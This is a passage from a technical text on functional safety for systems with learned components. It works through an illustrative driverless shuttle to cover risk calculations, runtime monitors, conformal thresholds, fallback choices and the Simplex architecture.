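| 99.75% | 99.75% | 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If heavy rain and similar causes account for 10 per cent of the misses, the rate cannot fall below 2 × 10⁻⁵, however good the lidar and the brakes are otherwise. The target can be met only if such shared causes account for fewer than one miss in 200. Buying a better lidar of the same kind would do little to lower the rate, but the team could take the shuttle out of service in heavy rain or add a monitor that rain does not affect.

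### Counting layers of protection

Layers-of-protection analysis uses the same calculation for a longer chain. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent layer and compares the result with a target. Chambers published a worked example for the self-driving factory vehicle described earlier. The initiating event is a navigation error, caused by concept drift, that would end in a collision. It occurs once in ten years.

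| Layer | Probability of failure | Comment on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's own anomaly detector | 0.1 | May fail with the main system if trained on similar data |
| Remote override by a person | 0.1 | Depends on fatigue and delay |
| Separate lidar-based collision avoidance | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

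Multiplying everything gives 10⁻⁶ collisions a year, a tenth of the 10⁻⁵ target, but the worksheet gives full credit to layers that may not be independent. If the anomaly detector fails along with the main system, the result is 10⁻⁵, which leaves no margin. The override and the stop button also both need an alert person. If the same tired operator is responsible for both, only one of them should count, and the result is 10⁻⁴, ten times the target. The recalculated figures support Chambers's conclusion that analysts cannot assume independence between layers.

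The oil industry uses the same idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the energy company Equinor, want technical barriers to be independent of one another as far as practicable. They criticise proposals for managing AI risk that rely too heavily on a human operator as the last barrier. They also point out that an AI application can affect a barrier without being one. For example, a program that helps control-room staff handle many alarms at once makes their response more reliable, or less reliable if it misleads them. In the factory worksheet, such a tool would change the operator's 0.1 but would not be listed as a layer.

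### How much driving would support the target

The company could instead test the shuttles by running them. If collisions occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). *T* must be long enough that a shuttle with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a collision. At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶, this means λ*T* = ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a failure rate at 95 per cent confidence takes a failure-free run whose length is three divided by that rate.

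Demonstrating a collision rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour takes about 3 million hours without a collision. That would take one shuttle 750 years, or a fleet of 100 seven and a half years. A single collision raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A shuttle that exactly met the target rate would complete the 3 million hours without a collision only one time in twenty, so it must be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. The hours count only if the route, weather and software stay representative, which is hard to ensure because few companies would leave a detector unchanged for seven years.

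Testing the parts separately takes far less effort. By the same rule, 30,000 conflicts without a miss (about 15,000 hours) would support the detector's miss rate of one in 10,000. About 600 staged misses without a collision would support a 99.5 per cent success rate for the monitor and fallback together. The 60 track runs in the hazard log are too few, because even with no collisions they would support a rate of only 95 per cent.

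The easiest way to stage a missed detection is to switch the detector off, but the test then lacks the rain, or whatever else would have caused the miss, that could also impair the lidar. Such tests therefore leave out the shared causes that set the floor in the table above.

### Harm that a per-event estimate misses

An hourly rate treats each collision as a separate event on one shuttle. Suppose an update makes the detector 50 times worse at noticing people, and the company installs it on 100 shuttles overnight. With the planned monitor and fallback, and no shared causes, one shuttle would run for about 12 weeks before its first collision, but the fleet would have roughly one collision a day from the first day.

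In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) follow the study of natural disasters in splitting risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and how vulnerable these are. They note that even a minimal hazard can end in disaster when exposure is high. (ISO 26262 uses "exposure" in a different sense.) Reducing exposure or vulnerability can therefore lower the risk without any change to the detector. Installing the update on five shuttles first would cut exposure by 95 per cent, and lower speeds near a school would make the people there less vulnerable.

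Harm can also spread to other services. One shuttle stopping beside the kerb is a safe state, but 100 stopping at once might block the streets that ambulances use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which harm spreads and grows, for analysts to apply between each step of a scenario. In one of its examples, careless developers use an AI system to write code, self-replicating scripts exploit weaknesses in that code, and the same security problems appear across critical infrastructure. Estimating the harm from each developer's program separately would make each one look minor.

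Some damage takes time to appear. Norwegian offshore law, as quoted by Ringstad and colleagues, defines a major accident as an acute incident that "immediately or subsequently" causes serious harm. Khlaaf's example of a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents darker skin shows why "subsequently" matters. A missed cancer may come to light only months later, when it may be harder to treat, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the classifier. A year without reported harm would therefore be weak evidence that such a system is safe, and the rule of three would be misleading if analysts counted that year as failure-free.

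### Whether a learned component can have a failure probability

All of these calculations need a number for the detector, and Khlaaf doubts that anyone can supply it. In conventional software, engineers work towards an integrity level with increasingly strict methods, such as static analysis (checking the code without running it), formal proof and comprehensive testing. Many of these methods do not carry over to learned models, and equivalents are missing or unfinished. The underlying reason is that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so good design is poor evidence of how the model will behave. Khlaaf concludes that determining and reducing the failure probabilities of AI systems are both open problems, and leaves estimating likelihoods to future work.

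Wisakanto and colleagues agree that nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates and combine them, as engineers do for a power grid. They still want numbers, and propose adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spaceflight and nuclear power. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, and write out step by step how each could lead to harm. They assign each scenario one of six severity levels and a broad likelihood band, and record their evidence and assumptions. Team members whose estimates differ widely compare their reasoning and settle on the highest reasonable figure. A spreadsheet then combines the scenarios into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so their method deliberately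 trades precision for coverage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then estimates how much AI adds, using a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked causes with a probability at each link). It also compares people's estimates with those from language models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods because analysts can update their estimates as new test results arrive. It also warns that experts may overrate the risk of failures that happened recently and publicly.

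Khlaaf is right that no one can soundly derive a failure rate like 10⁻⁶ from a learned component's design. The argument is weaker against measuring the rate, since ordinary testing can support a miss rate of one in 10,000 for a fixed detector on a fixed route. Measurement fails when the target rate is very low, or when no test sample can represent all the system's uses.

Wisakanto and colleagues have shown that assessors can write down their reasoning in a form that others can check, but not that the resulting bands are accurate. Their spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and estimates of unprecedented events may never be properly checked.

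Rough numbers are still useful for some decisions. A guess of 10 per cent for shared causes was enough for the shuttle's engineers to see that better brakes would not help, and they would have reached the same conclusion at 5 or 20 per cent. A rough guess is not enough to support a claim that the shuttle meets the 10⁻⁶ target, because the claim would hold at 0.1 per cent but fail at 1 per cent.

### Who accepts the risk that remains

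Under the US military standard, an authority named in defence policy must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. This representative must come from the organisation whose people and equipment are exposed, and be of equal rank to the person accepting the risk. If experience in service shows that the risk is higher than estimated, someone must accept it again.

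The EU AI Act duties described earlier require no such second signature and set no figure for acceptable residual risk. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets "acceptable" through the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and others are too small to need further reduction. For risks in between, the provider must keep reducing the risk until the burden of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Teichmann adds that the provider should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures can't bring its risk down to an acceptable level.

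Suppose a thermal camera for the shuttle costs €20,000 over ten years and prevents nine in ten of the remaining collisions. At 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, a shuttle would have 1.6 collisions in that time without the camera, so the camera costs about €14,000 per collision prevented, and the company could not justify leaving it out. A second new sensor with the same price and effect, if truly independent, would cost about €140,000 per collision prevented and bring the rate below the target of 10⁻⁶. Even then, ALARP would require the company to consider a third, at about €1.4 million per collision prevented, which it might reasonably have to fit if many of those collisions would be fatal.

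This is Teichmann's interpretation. The Act's wording is arguably stricter, since it limits design measures by technical feasibility, not cost. Teichmann also acknowledges that the principle is not enough when the harm is discrimination or loss of privacy. The Act leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to decide how much bias is acceptable, although the choice is as much political and ethical as technical.

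The shuttle's pedestrians are in a weaker position than the soldiers, because they bear most of the risk and nobody signs for them. An approval authority can partly make up for this, provided it sees the assumptions as well as the total. The updated entry in the hazard log should therefore include both (illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour at 7 m/s; could be fatal |
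| Target | 10⁻⁶ an hour, set by the company's board |
| Weakest assumption | Only 10 per cent of misses also blind the lidar; based on judgement, not yet tested |
| Decision | Not accepted. No passengers at 7 m/s until the engineers have a monitor that heavy rain does not blind |

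## How a system detects that a fallback is needed

Under the hazard log, the faster shuttle can't carry passengers until the engineers have a monitor that works in heavy rain. A rain gauge would help, even though it can't detect pedestrians, because it can detect when rain is heavy enough to make both the camera and the lidar unreliable. The shuttle can then stop before anyone steps out in front of it.

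### From a log row to a trigger

To turn a row of the hazard log into a fallback trigger, the engineers need an observable sign of the causal scenario, a threshold for that sign, and a deadline by which the fallback must start. All the shuttle's figures are illustrative.

| | Low sun | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scenario | Detector misses a man with the sun behind him | Rain impairs the camera and the lidar together |
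| Observable sign | Lidar shows an object that the detector does not report | Reading from a rain gauge on the roof |
| Threshold | Object in the path within 15 metres | More than 7.7 mm an hour, averaged over a minute |
| Deadline | 0.97 seconds, including the time the brakes need to build up | A few minutes |

The braking distance sets the deadline for low sun. At 7 metres per second, a shuttle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 7² / (2 × 3) = 8.2 metres to stop. An object 15 metres ahead leaves 6.8 metres to spare, which the shuttle covers in 0.97 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up and the next lidar comparison is 0.1 seconds away, 0.57 seconds remain, which is enough for a few more lidar readings but not for a remote operator to study the video.

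The rain trigger can be slower. With two conflicts an hour, the chance of one during a one-minute check is about 3 per cent, and averaging over a minute keeps a puddle splash from stopping the shuttle.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) systematically derives such limits for a car that parks itself. It starts from the danger of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object and uses a fault tree to trace that danger to conditions that sensors can measure, such as light, fog, rain and speed. It then divides each condition into bands. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, the limit used for the shuttle above.

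They then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a node, and each AND or OR becomes a table of probabilities. While the car is driving, the network combines the car's weather and speed readings with estimates of how complete the training data are, how thorough the tests were and how uncertain the model is, and produces a confidence score.

The advantage of this method is that engineers can trace the score's environmental inputs back to causes of the hazard. But there is little evidence that it works. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and the demonstration in a driving simulator gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits automatically from simulated drives, but somebody should check the result. In their example, two rules with the same limits on light, fog and sun angle contradict each other about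 whether a car at 60 km/h in dry weather is inside the operational design domain.

### Six kinds of monitor

The rain gauge checks whether the shuttle has left its **operational design domain**. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this kind because they apply simple rules to weather, place, speed and similar conditions. Engineers can sometimes calculate how much such a check helps. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant for use in Germany. Half of its out-of-scope uses occur abroad, so a location check that catches 99 per cent of those catches 49.5 per cent of all out-of-scope uses. Monitors of this kind do not detect errors that occur within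 the stated limits, such as a missed pedestrian on a clear day.

**Sensor and hardware checks** look for missing frames, failed self-tests and abnormal signals. They detect a dead camera or a loose cable but not the low sun. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, write that fault detection by signal processing works well only for processes in a steady state, which is rare for a vehicle in traffic.

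**Out-of-distribution detection** compares each input with the training data. It can catch fog, a badly adjusted camera or a type of object that is new to the model, even if nobody wrote a rule for it. It misses errors on inputs that resemble the training data. Its detection rate is also hard to establish, because nobody has a representative sample of the inputs missing from the training data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* concludes that developers can measure the false-alarm rate of such a monitor but not its absolute detection rate.

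Monitors of **model uncertainty** check the model's own output for signs that it may be wrong. The simplest sign is a low confidence score. In Monte Carlo dropout, the system runs the same image through the network several times with random parts switched off, and widely varying answers are a warning. Engineers can also train several models and compare their answers. These methods can catch borderline cases, but repeated runs, or models trained on the same pictures, may all make the same confident mistake, such as reporting that an occupied road is empty, and comparing their answers then gives no warning.

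**Disagreement between independent channels** can signal that a fallback is needed, as with the shuttle's lidar. It can reveal a confident error on a familiar image, but it misses anything that defeats both channels, such as heavy rain or a well-prepared attacker. An independent channel is also hard to arrange for some tasks, since Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. For example, a lidar can detect an object in the road but can't read a speed limit sign.

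The remaining monitors look for **violations of physical or logical rules**. A person can't move ten metres in a tenth of a second or vanish from the middle of an open road, and a vehicle doesn't turn into a bicycle. A rule against changing labels might have triggered an alarm in Tempe. But these monitors miss errors that produce a physically possible output. If the detector never reports the man, its output describes an empty road, which breaks no rule.

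### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitoring neural networks has focused on out-of-distribution detection, because models tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should aim to reject wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs, since an unfamiliar input may still produce a correct output. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, also judges monitors by how well they reject wrong outputs.

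One example uses a classifier that labels small pictures of animals and vehicles. It was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images and 80.4 per cent of noticeably brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also accept the 6.3 per cent of ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution. They ran 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or adversarial.

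Those figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the tests contained many unfamiliar images and a real system may receive few. Suppose one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the classifier gets all of those wrong, along with 6.3 per cent of the rest. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would then catch only about 14 per cent of the errors.

The comparison of six real monitors led to a similar conclusion, since the monitors ranked differently at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding errors. Guérin and colleagues also found a simple improvement. Monitors usually treat all the training data as examples of normal input, including the pictures that the network gets wrong. When the researchers left those pictures out for one monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

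Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the design limits. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images. The third flagged a detection if the network's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

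| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images that had an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | |
| Design limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first three columns are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them. Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 31 per cent of the images needlessly. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, because the number of errors they caught together was close to the sum of what each caught separately. But the last column shows that an image rejected by either of the first two monitors was hardly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random, since about 20 per cent of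 all the images contained an error.

The image-property monitor did better on deliberately corrupted images, but often by rejecting nearly everything. With the mildest random noise, it caught every error but also rejected almost every correct result. With a medium frosted blur, it caught only about 6 of the 39 errors in every 100 images. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. They judged each image separately, though, and a landing system could tolerate some rejections if a usable image followed a moment later.

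### Setting the threshold from costs

A more sensitive monitor catches more failures and causes more needless stops, so the engineers have to decide how many of one are worth how many of the other. Let *p* be the probability that the detector has failed, given what the monitor shows. If the shuttle stops although the detector was working, the cost is C_stop. If the shuttle carries on although the detector has failed, the cost is C_harm averted, the harm that a stop would have prevented, less the cost of the stop itself. The expected costs are:

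- stopping: (1 − *p*) × C_stop;
- carrying on: *p* × C_harm averted.

Stopping is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm averted)

Suppose a needless emergency stop costs €500 on average, mainly because a standing passenger may fall, and a stop in a real failure prevents harm valued at €1 million. The shuttle should then stop if the probability that the detector has missed somebody reaches the threshold of 500 / 1,000,500, or about one in 2,000.

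Suppose the monitor detects 90 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the encounters in which the detector is working. In 10,000 encounters, the detector fails once, which produces 0.9 real alarms on average. The other 9,999 encounters produce about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 110 is real. At two encounters an hour, the shuttle makes a needless emergency stop about every 50 hours, when ordinary braking would have been enough.

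The shuttle should respond to the alarm even though only about 0.9 per cent of alarms indicate a real failure, because that probability is still roughly 18 times the threshold. The following table compares this setting with a more sensitive and a less sensitive one.

| Failures detected | False alarms per encounter | Alarms that are real | Time between needless stops | Cost per 10,000 encounters |
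|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 hours | €510,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 110 | 50 hours | €150,000 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 1 in 15 | 500 hours | €305,000 |

The middle setting is the cheapest, but it is not safe enough. The company's target is for the monitor and the fallback together to succeed in 99.5 per cent of dangerous misses, and even the most sensitive setting falls short. The engineers can use the cost rule only to choose between settings that meet the target. Since none do, they need a better monitor.

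The threshold also depends on where the shuttle is. A needless stop on the level crossing might cost €20,000 on average, because a train could come. That raises the threshold there to about 2 per cent, so an alarm that is real 0.9 per cent of the time no longer justifies stopping.

The false-alarm rate above covers only encounters with people. The lidar unit compares its readings with the detector's reports ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, mostly on an empty road. Even one false alarm per million comparisons would add a needless stop about every 28 hours. A monitor that performs very well in a test of single images can therefore be unusable in service.

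### Calibrating a threshold on past failures

The cost rule needs a probability, but many monitors produce only a score, such as how strongly the lidar and the camera disagree. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a threshold for such a score directly from recorded failures. For the shuttle, with a limit of 5 per cent on missed failures, it would work as follows:

1. Collect 19 cases in which the detector failed, and record the monitor's score in each.
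2. Set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, so that the monitor would have caught them all.
3. Sound the alarm whenever a new score reaches the threshold.

If the next failure is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it ranks lowest, which has a 1/20, or 5 per cent, chance of happening. In general, *N* recorded failures can support a limit no lower than 1/(*N* + 1), as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. With 39 failures, the engineers could use the second-lowest score and keep the 5 per cent limit, so a single odd case would no longer set the threshold. Luo and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which needs more than 19 failures, and find that about 30 work well in practice.

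The rule of three requires about 60 failures without a miss to support a 5 per cent limit, compared with 19 for the conformal method, because it gives 95 per cent confidence that a particular monitor's miss rate is within the limit. The conformal limit is an average over all the sets of failures that the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a worse threshold. With 19 failures, the chance that the monitor's true miss rate exceeds 5 per cent is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent, and the chance that it exceeds 10 per cent is about 14 per cent.

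Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) flying among obstacles that its control software did not know about. The drone crashed in 52 per cent of the demonstration flights. They used 25 recorded crashes to build a warning system with a miss limit of 20 per cent. The system measured how close the drone's position, angle and speed were to those in past crashes and in safe flight. The drone did not crash in 50 further flights with the warning system. In 20 repetitions, each with new data and 500 test flights, the proportion of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within the guaranteed limit.

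They also tried a version that used only safe flights and raised the alarm when the drone was far from all of them. It kept the same limit on misses but gave many false alarms, because a new starting position could be far from any recorded flight and still be safe. Guérin and colleagues found the same weakness in out-of-distribution detection.

The limit covers only misses, so a monitor that sounded the alarm constantly would meet it. Luo and colleagues report that false alarms stayed below 1 per cent in many of their tests, which included a driver warning system run on real driving data. The number of false alarms depends on how well the score separates dangerous cases from safe ones.

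The guarantee no longer holds when new failures differ from the recorded ones, for example after the first snow, after the engineers retrain the detector, or when an attacker chooses the case. The engineers would then need a new set of failures. The shuttle has about 0.8 dangerous misses a year, so a single vehicle would take 24 years to produce 19. A limit of 0.5 per cent would require 199 failures. The company would have to stage most of them on a track or in a simulator, and then it could no longer assume that failures in service are like the staged ones.

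The limit also applies to each failure separately. Luo and colleagues caution that missed warnings may cluster, which matters little to a driver who rarely needs a warning but a great deal to a company with a large fleet. In two sets of real driving data, they found no strong correlation between misses. A single cloudburst could still impair all the shutt

les' monitors in town at once.

### SafeML and the misread speed limit

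SafeML is a monitor that measures how far new data lie from the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, combined it with a Bayesian network in a simulated platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles that follow a human driver. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and SafeML checks each image in three steps:

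1. It compares the image's red, green and blue values with those of training images of the predicted sign. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. If every value is 0.2 lower, the distance is 0.2.
2. It draws random samples to estimate how often a distance at least this large would arise by chance. This proportion is the p-value.
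3. It flags the image as unreliable if the p-value for any of the three colours is 0.01 or lower.

If the p-values are accurate, between 1 and 3 per cent of perfectly ordinary images will also get a flag.

The Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It then gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle should fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

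Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state even when the vehicle was breaking the real speed limit. In one case, the neural network read an 80 km/h sign as 120, and SafeML flagged the image. Such a flag could raise the probability of a critical failure from 4 to 54 per cent, although the speed and distance looked normal.

The study does not show how often this would work. Its main table of SafeML results has ten cases. SafeML flagged eight, but two of those were false alarms because the neural network had read the signs correctly. The text describes the two unflagged cases as misread signs, but the table lists both as correct. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge "occasional false negatives", meaning misread signs that SafeML failed to flag, but do not count them. They also concentrated on images that the neural network had misread, so the false-alarm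 rate in ordinary driving is unknown.

They assume the vehicle should act on the most probable state, which ignores how much harm each kind of error would do. Without a flag, the Bayesian network still put the probability of a critical failure at about 4 per cent. If that figure is right, weighing the expected harms would favour the fallback whenever the harm averted is more than about 24 times the harm from a needless switch to simpler cruise control. The harm averted very likely exceeds that threshold when a vehicle is following closely behind another at motorway speed.

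## How a fallback is designed

When a trigger fires, the shuttle has to give up normal driving and head for a safe state, and the right safe state depends on the hazard. Stopping suits a warehouse robot, which can usually stand in an aisle for an hour without hurting anyone. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and the shuttle must not stop on the level crossing. (All the shuttle's figures are again illustrative.)

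### Choosing the safe state

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The shuttle's safe state therefore depends on the hazard. If a person is in the road, the shuttle is safe once it has stopped short of them, but if a train is approaching, it is safe anywhere off the crossing.

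SAE J3016 defines the standard terms for automated driving, including minimal risk condition and the levels of automation. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them, while a Level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The shuttle has no driver, so it needs a Level 4 fallback, and its safety can't depend on the remote operator answering. J3016 allows stopping either in the lane or at the roadside, so the designers must choose between them for each hazard.

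A mistake in the safety requirements can undo good engineering later. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check the software properly against its safety requirements. It traces the failures to the requirements themselves. Its example is the Boeing 737's MCAS software, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A shuttle would fail in the same way if it braked exactly as required but stopped on the level crossing, because its requirements did not rule out stopping there.

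Designers can sometimes remove the problem by changing the plan. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that a driverless shuttle could run on a dedicated track or rails instead of a shared route, so it would not need sophisticated AI to see its surroundings. This is the simplest fallback if the town has room for a track, but the rest of this section assumes it doesn't.

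### Five kinds of fallback

| Fallback | When it is suitable | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Standing still is safe at that spot | Person in the path |
| Degraded operation | The normal system can still do an easier task | Heavy rain: crawl to the next stop |
| Simpler backup | The task can't end at once, but a crude version will do | Detector crashes on the level crossing: drive straight off at walking pace, using the lidar |
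| Redundant channel | A crude version would be dangerous | Second brake circuit |
| Handover to a person | The situation needs judgement and can wait | Shuttle at rest behind a broken-down lorry |

To match a fallback to a row of the hazard log, the engineers can work through these questions in order:

1. Which parts still work after the cause in this row? The fallback may use only those.
2. Is it safe to stand still wherever the shuttle could be when the trigger fires, and is there room to brake? If so, stop.
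3. If not, what is the least the shuttle must do to reach a place where it can stop? Use degraded operation if the normal controller can manage it, and a simpler backup otherwise.
4. Does the fallback depend on a function that must keep its full performance? Give that function a redundant channel.
5. Does somebody have to use judgement before the shuttle can carry on? Bring it to rest first, then hand over.

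The same failure can need two fallbacks, depending on where it happens. If the detector crashes on an ordinary street, the shuttle stops, but if it crashes while the shuttle is on the crossing, the shuttle has to drive off before stopping. Handover to a person comes last because they may need many seconds to understand what is happening.

A redundant channel helps only if it doesn't share the first channel's weakness. TR 5469, also published in full by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Separate labelling rules would keep a second learned detector from making the umbrella mistake described earlier.

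### The shuttle's time budget

A fallback also has to finish in time. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

At 7 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, the second term is the 8.2 metres calculated earlier. The total is 11.7 metres with a delay of 0.5 seconds and 22.2 metres with a delay of 2 seconds.

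The lidar unit takes about half a second to respond, made up of the 0.4 seconds already allowed for its next reading and the brakes, plus 0.1 seconds of computing. Two seconds would be quick for a remote operator to notice an alarm, look at the video and press a button. If a man appears 15 metres ahead, the lidar unit stops the shuttle 3.3 metres short of him. With the operator's two-second delay, the shuttle would hardly have begun to slow down and would hit him at 6.6 metres per second.

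The deadline therefore follows from the distance at which people appear.

| Person appears at | Time left before full braking must start, at 7 m/s | Highest speed at which a 0.5-second delay is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2.4 s | 7 m/s (the speed limit) |
| 15 m | 0.97 s | 7 m/s (the speed limit) |
| 10 m | 0.26 s | 6.4 m/s |
| 6 m | None | 4.7 m/s |

The last row might describe a street with parked vans, where a child can step out six metres ahead of the shuttle. A faster monitor would not help there, because braking alone takes more than six metres. The shuttle therefore has to pass the vans at 4.7 metres per second or less.

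The budget also depends on the brakes. If wet leaves reduce braking to 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 15.8 metres to stop after a half-second delay, and the 15-metre trigger in the hazard log fires too late. Braking at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road would cut the distance to 8.4 metres, but standing passengers would be more likely to fall. The engineers should base the budget on the weakest braking possible within the operational design domain, or make the shuttle slow down when the road is slippery.

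### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could run new control software without trusting it. It has three parts. An unverified complex controller, here the learned one, does the normal driving. A verified simple controller can bring the system to a safe state. A verified switch selects which of the two is in control.

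The switch works with the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover. Suppose an obstacle stands D metres ahead, and 0.4 seconds pass between the switch's decision and full braking. The shuttle can then recover if

D ≥ 0.4v + v² / 6

At 7 metres per second, the edge of this set is at 11.0 metres. Ten times a second, the following happens:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as speeding up.
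2. The switch works out the worst state that the shuttle could reach by the next check. At the shuttle's greatest acceleration, 1 metre per second squared, it would be 0.7 metres closer and moving at 7.1 metres per second.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the proposed command goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

With these numbers, the switch acts at 11.9 metres. If it waited until 11.0 metres, the shuttle might be at 10.3 metres by the next check, too close for braking to prevent a collision. TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, includes the same condition. The decision to switch has to ensure that the system can still reach a safe state, allowing for its inertia.

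Nobody needs to know why the learned controller issued a command to speed up. The company can retrain the controller every week without repeating the proof, as long as the switch, the simple controller and the assumptions behind them stay the same. The learned software must also be unable to crash the switch's computer or block the switch's access to the brakes, a separation that Bloomfield and Rushby call partitioning.

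The Simplex switch improves on the trigger in the hazard log, which fires only where the detector reports nobody. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly, so such a trigger would not have fired. The Simplex switch uses only the lidar's distance and the shuttle's speed, but it also stops the shuttle for a drifting plastic bag that the detector correctly ignored.

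The proof holds only if the engineers' figures for braking and distance are correct and the obstacle is stationary, as they assumed. If a child runs out five metres ahead, the shuttle is immediately outside the recoverable set, and switching to the fallback cannot bring it back. The engineers have to deal with that case in advance through the speed limits in the table above.

A related design limits the learned controller's output instead of replacing it. TR 5469 calls this a safety cage, and warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it imitates the limiter. Barrier functions, a method from control theory, set looser limits by calculating a region that the system will not leave. They don't steer the system back towards the safer part of that region, so TR 5469 suggests using them to decide when to switch to a conventional controller, which for the shuttle would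 be much like Simplex.

### Keeping an escape plan

Simplex takes over at the edge of the recoverable set, but a controller can also plan so that the shuttle seldom gets there. In model predictive control, a computer plans the next few seconds of movement, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with fresh sensor readings. The fallback-safe version makes two plans each time. The normal plan uses all the information available to the shuttle. The escape plan uses only what would still work if the detector failed, and it ends in a safe state. Both plans must start with the same step.

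A shuttle that sets off with an escape plan will always have one, because each step it carries out also belongs to an escape plan, and the rest of that plan is still available afterwards. If the computer finds a new pair of plans, the shuttle drives on; otherwise, it follows the rest of the old escape plan.

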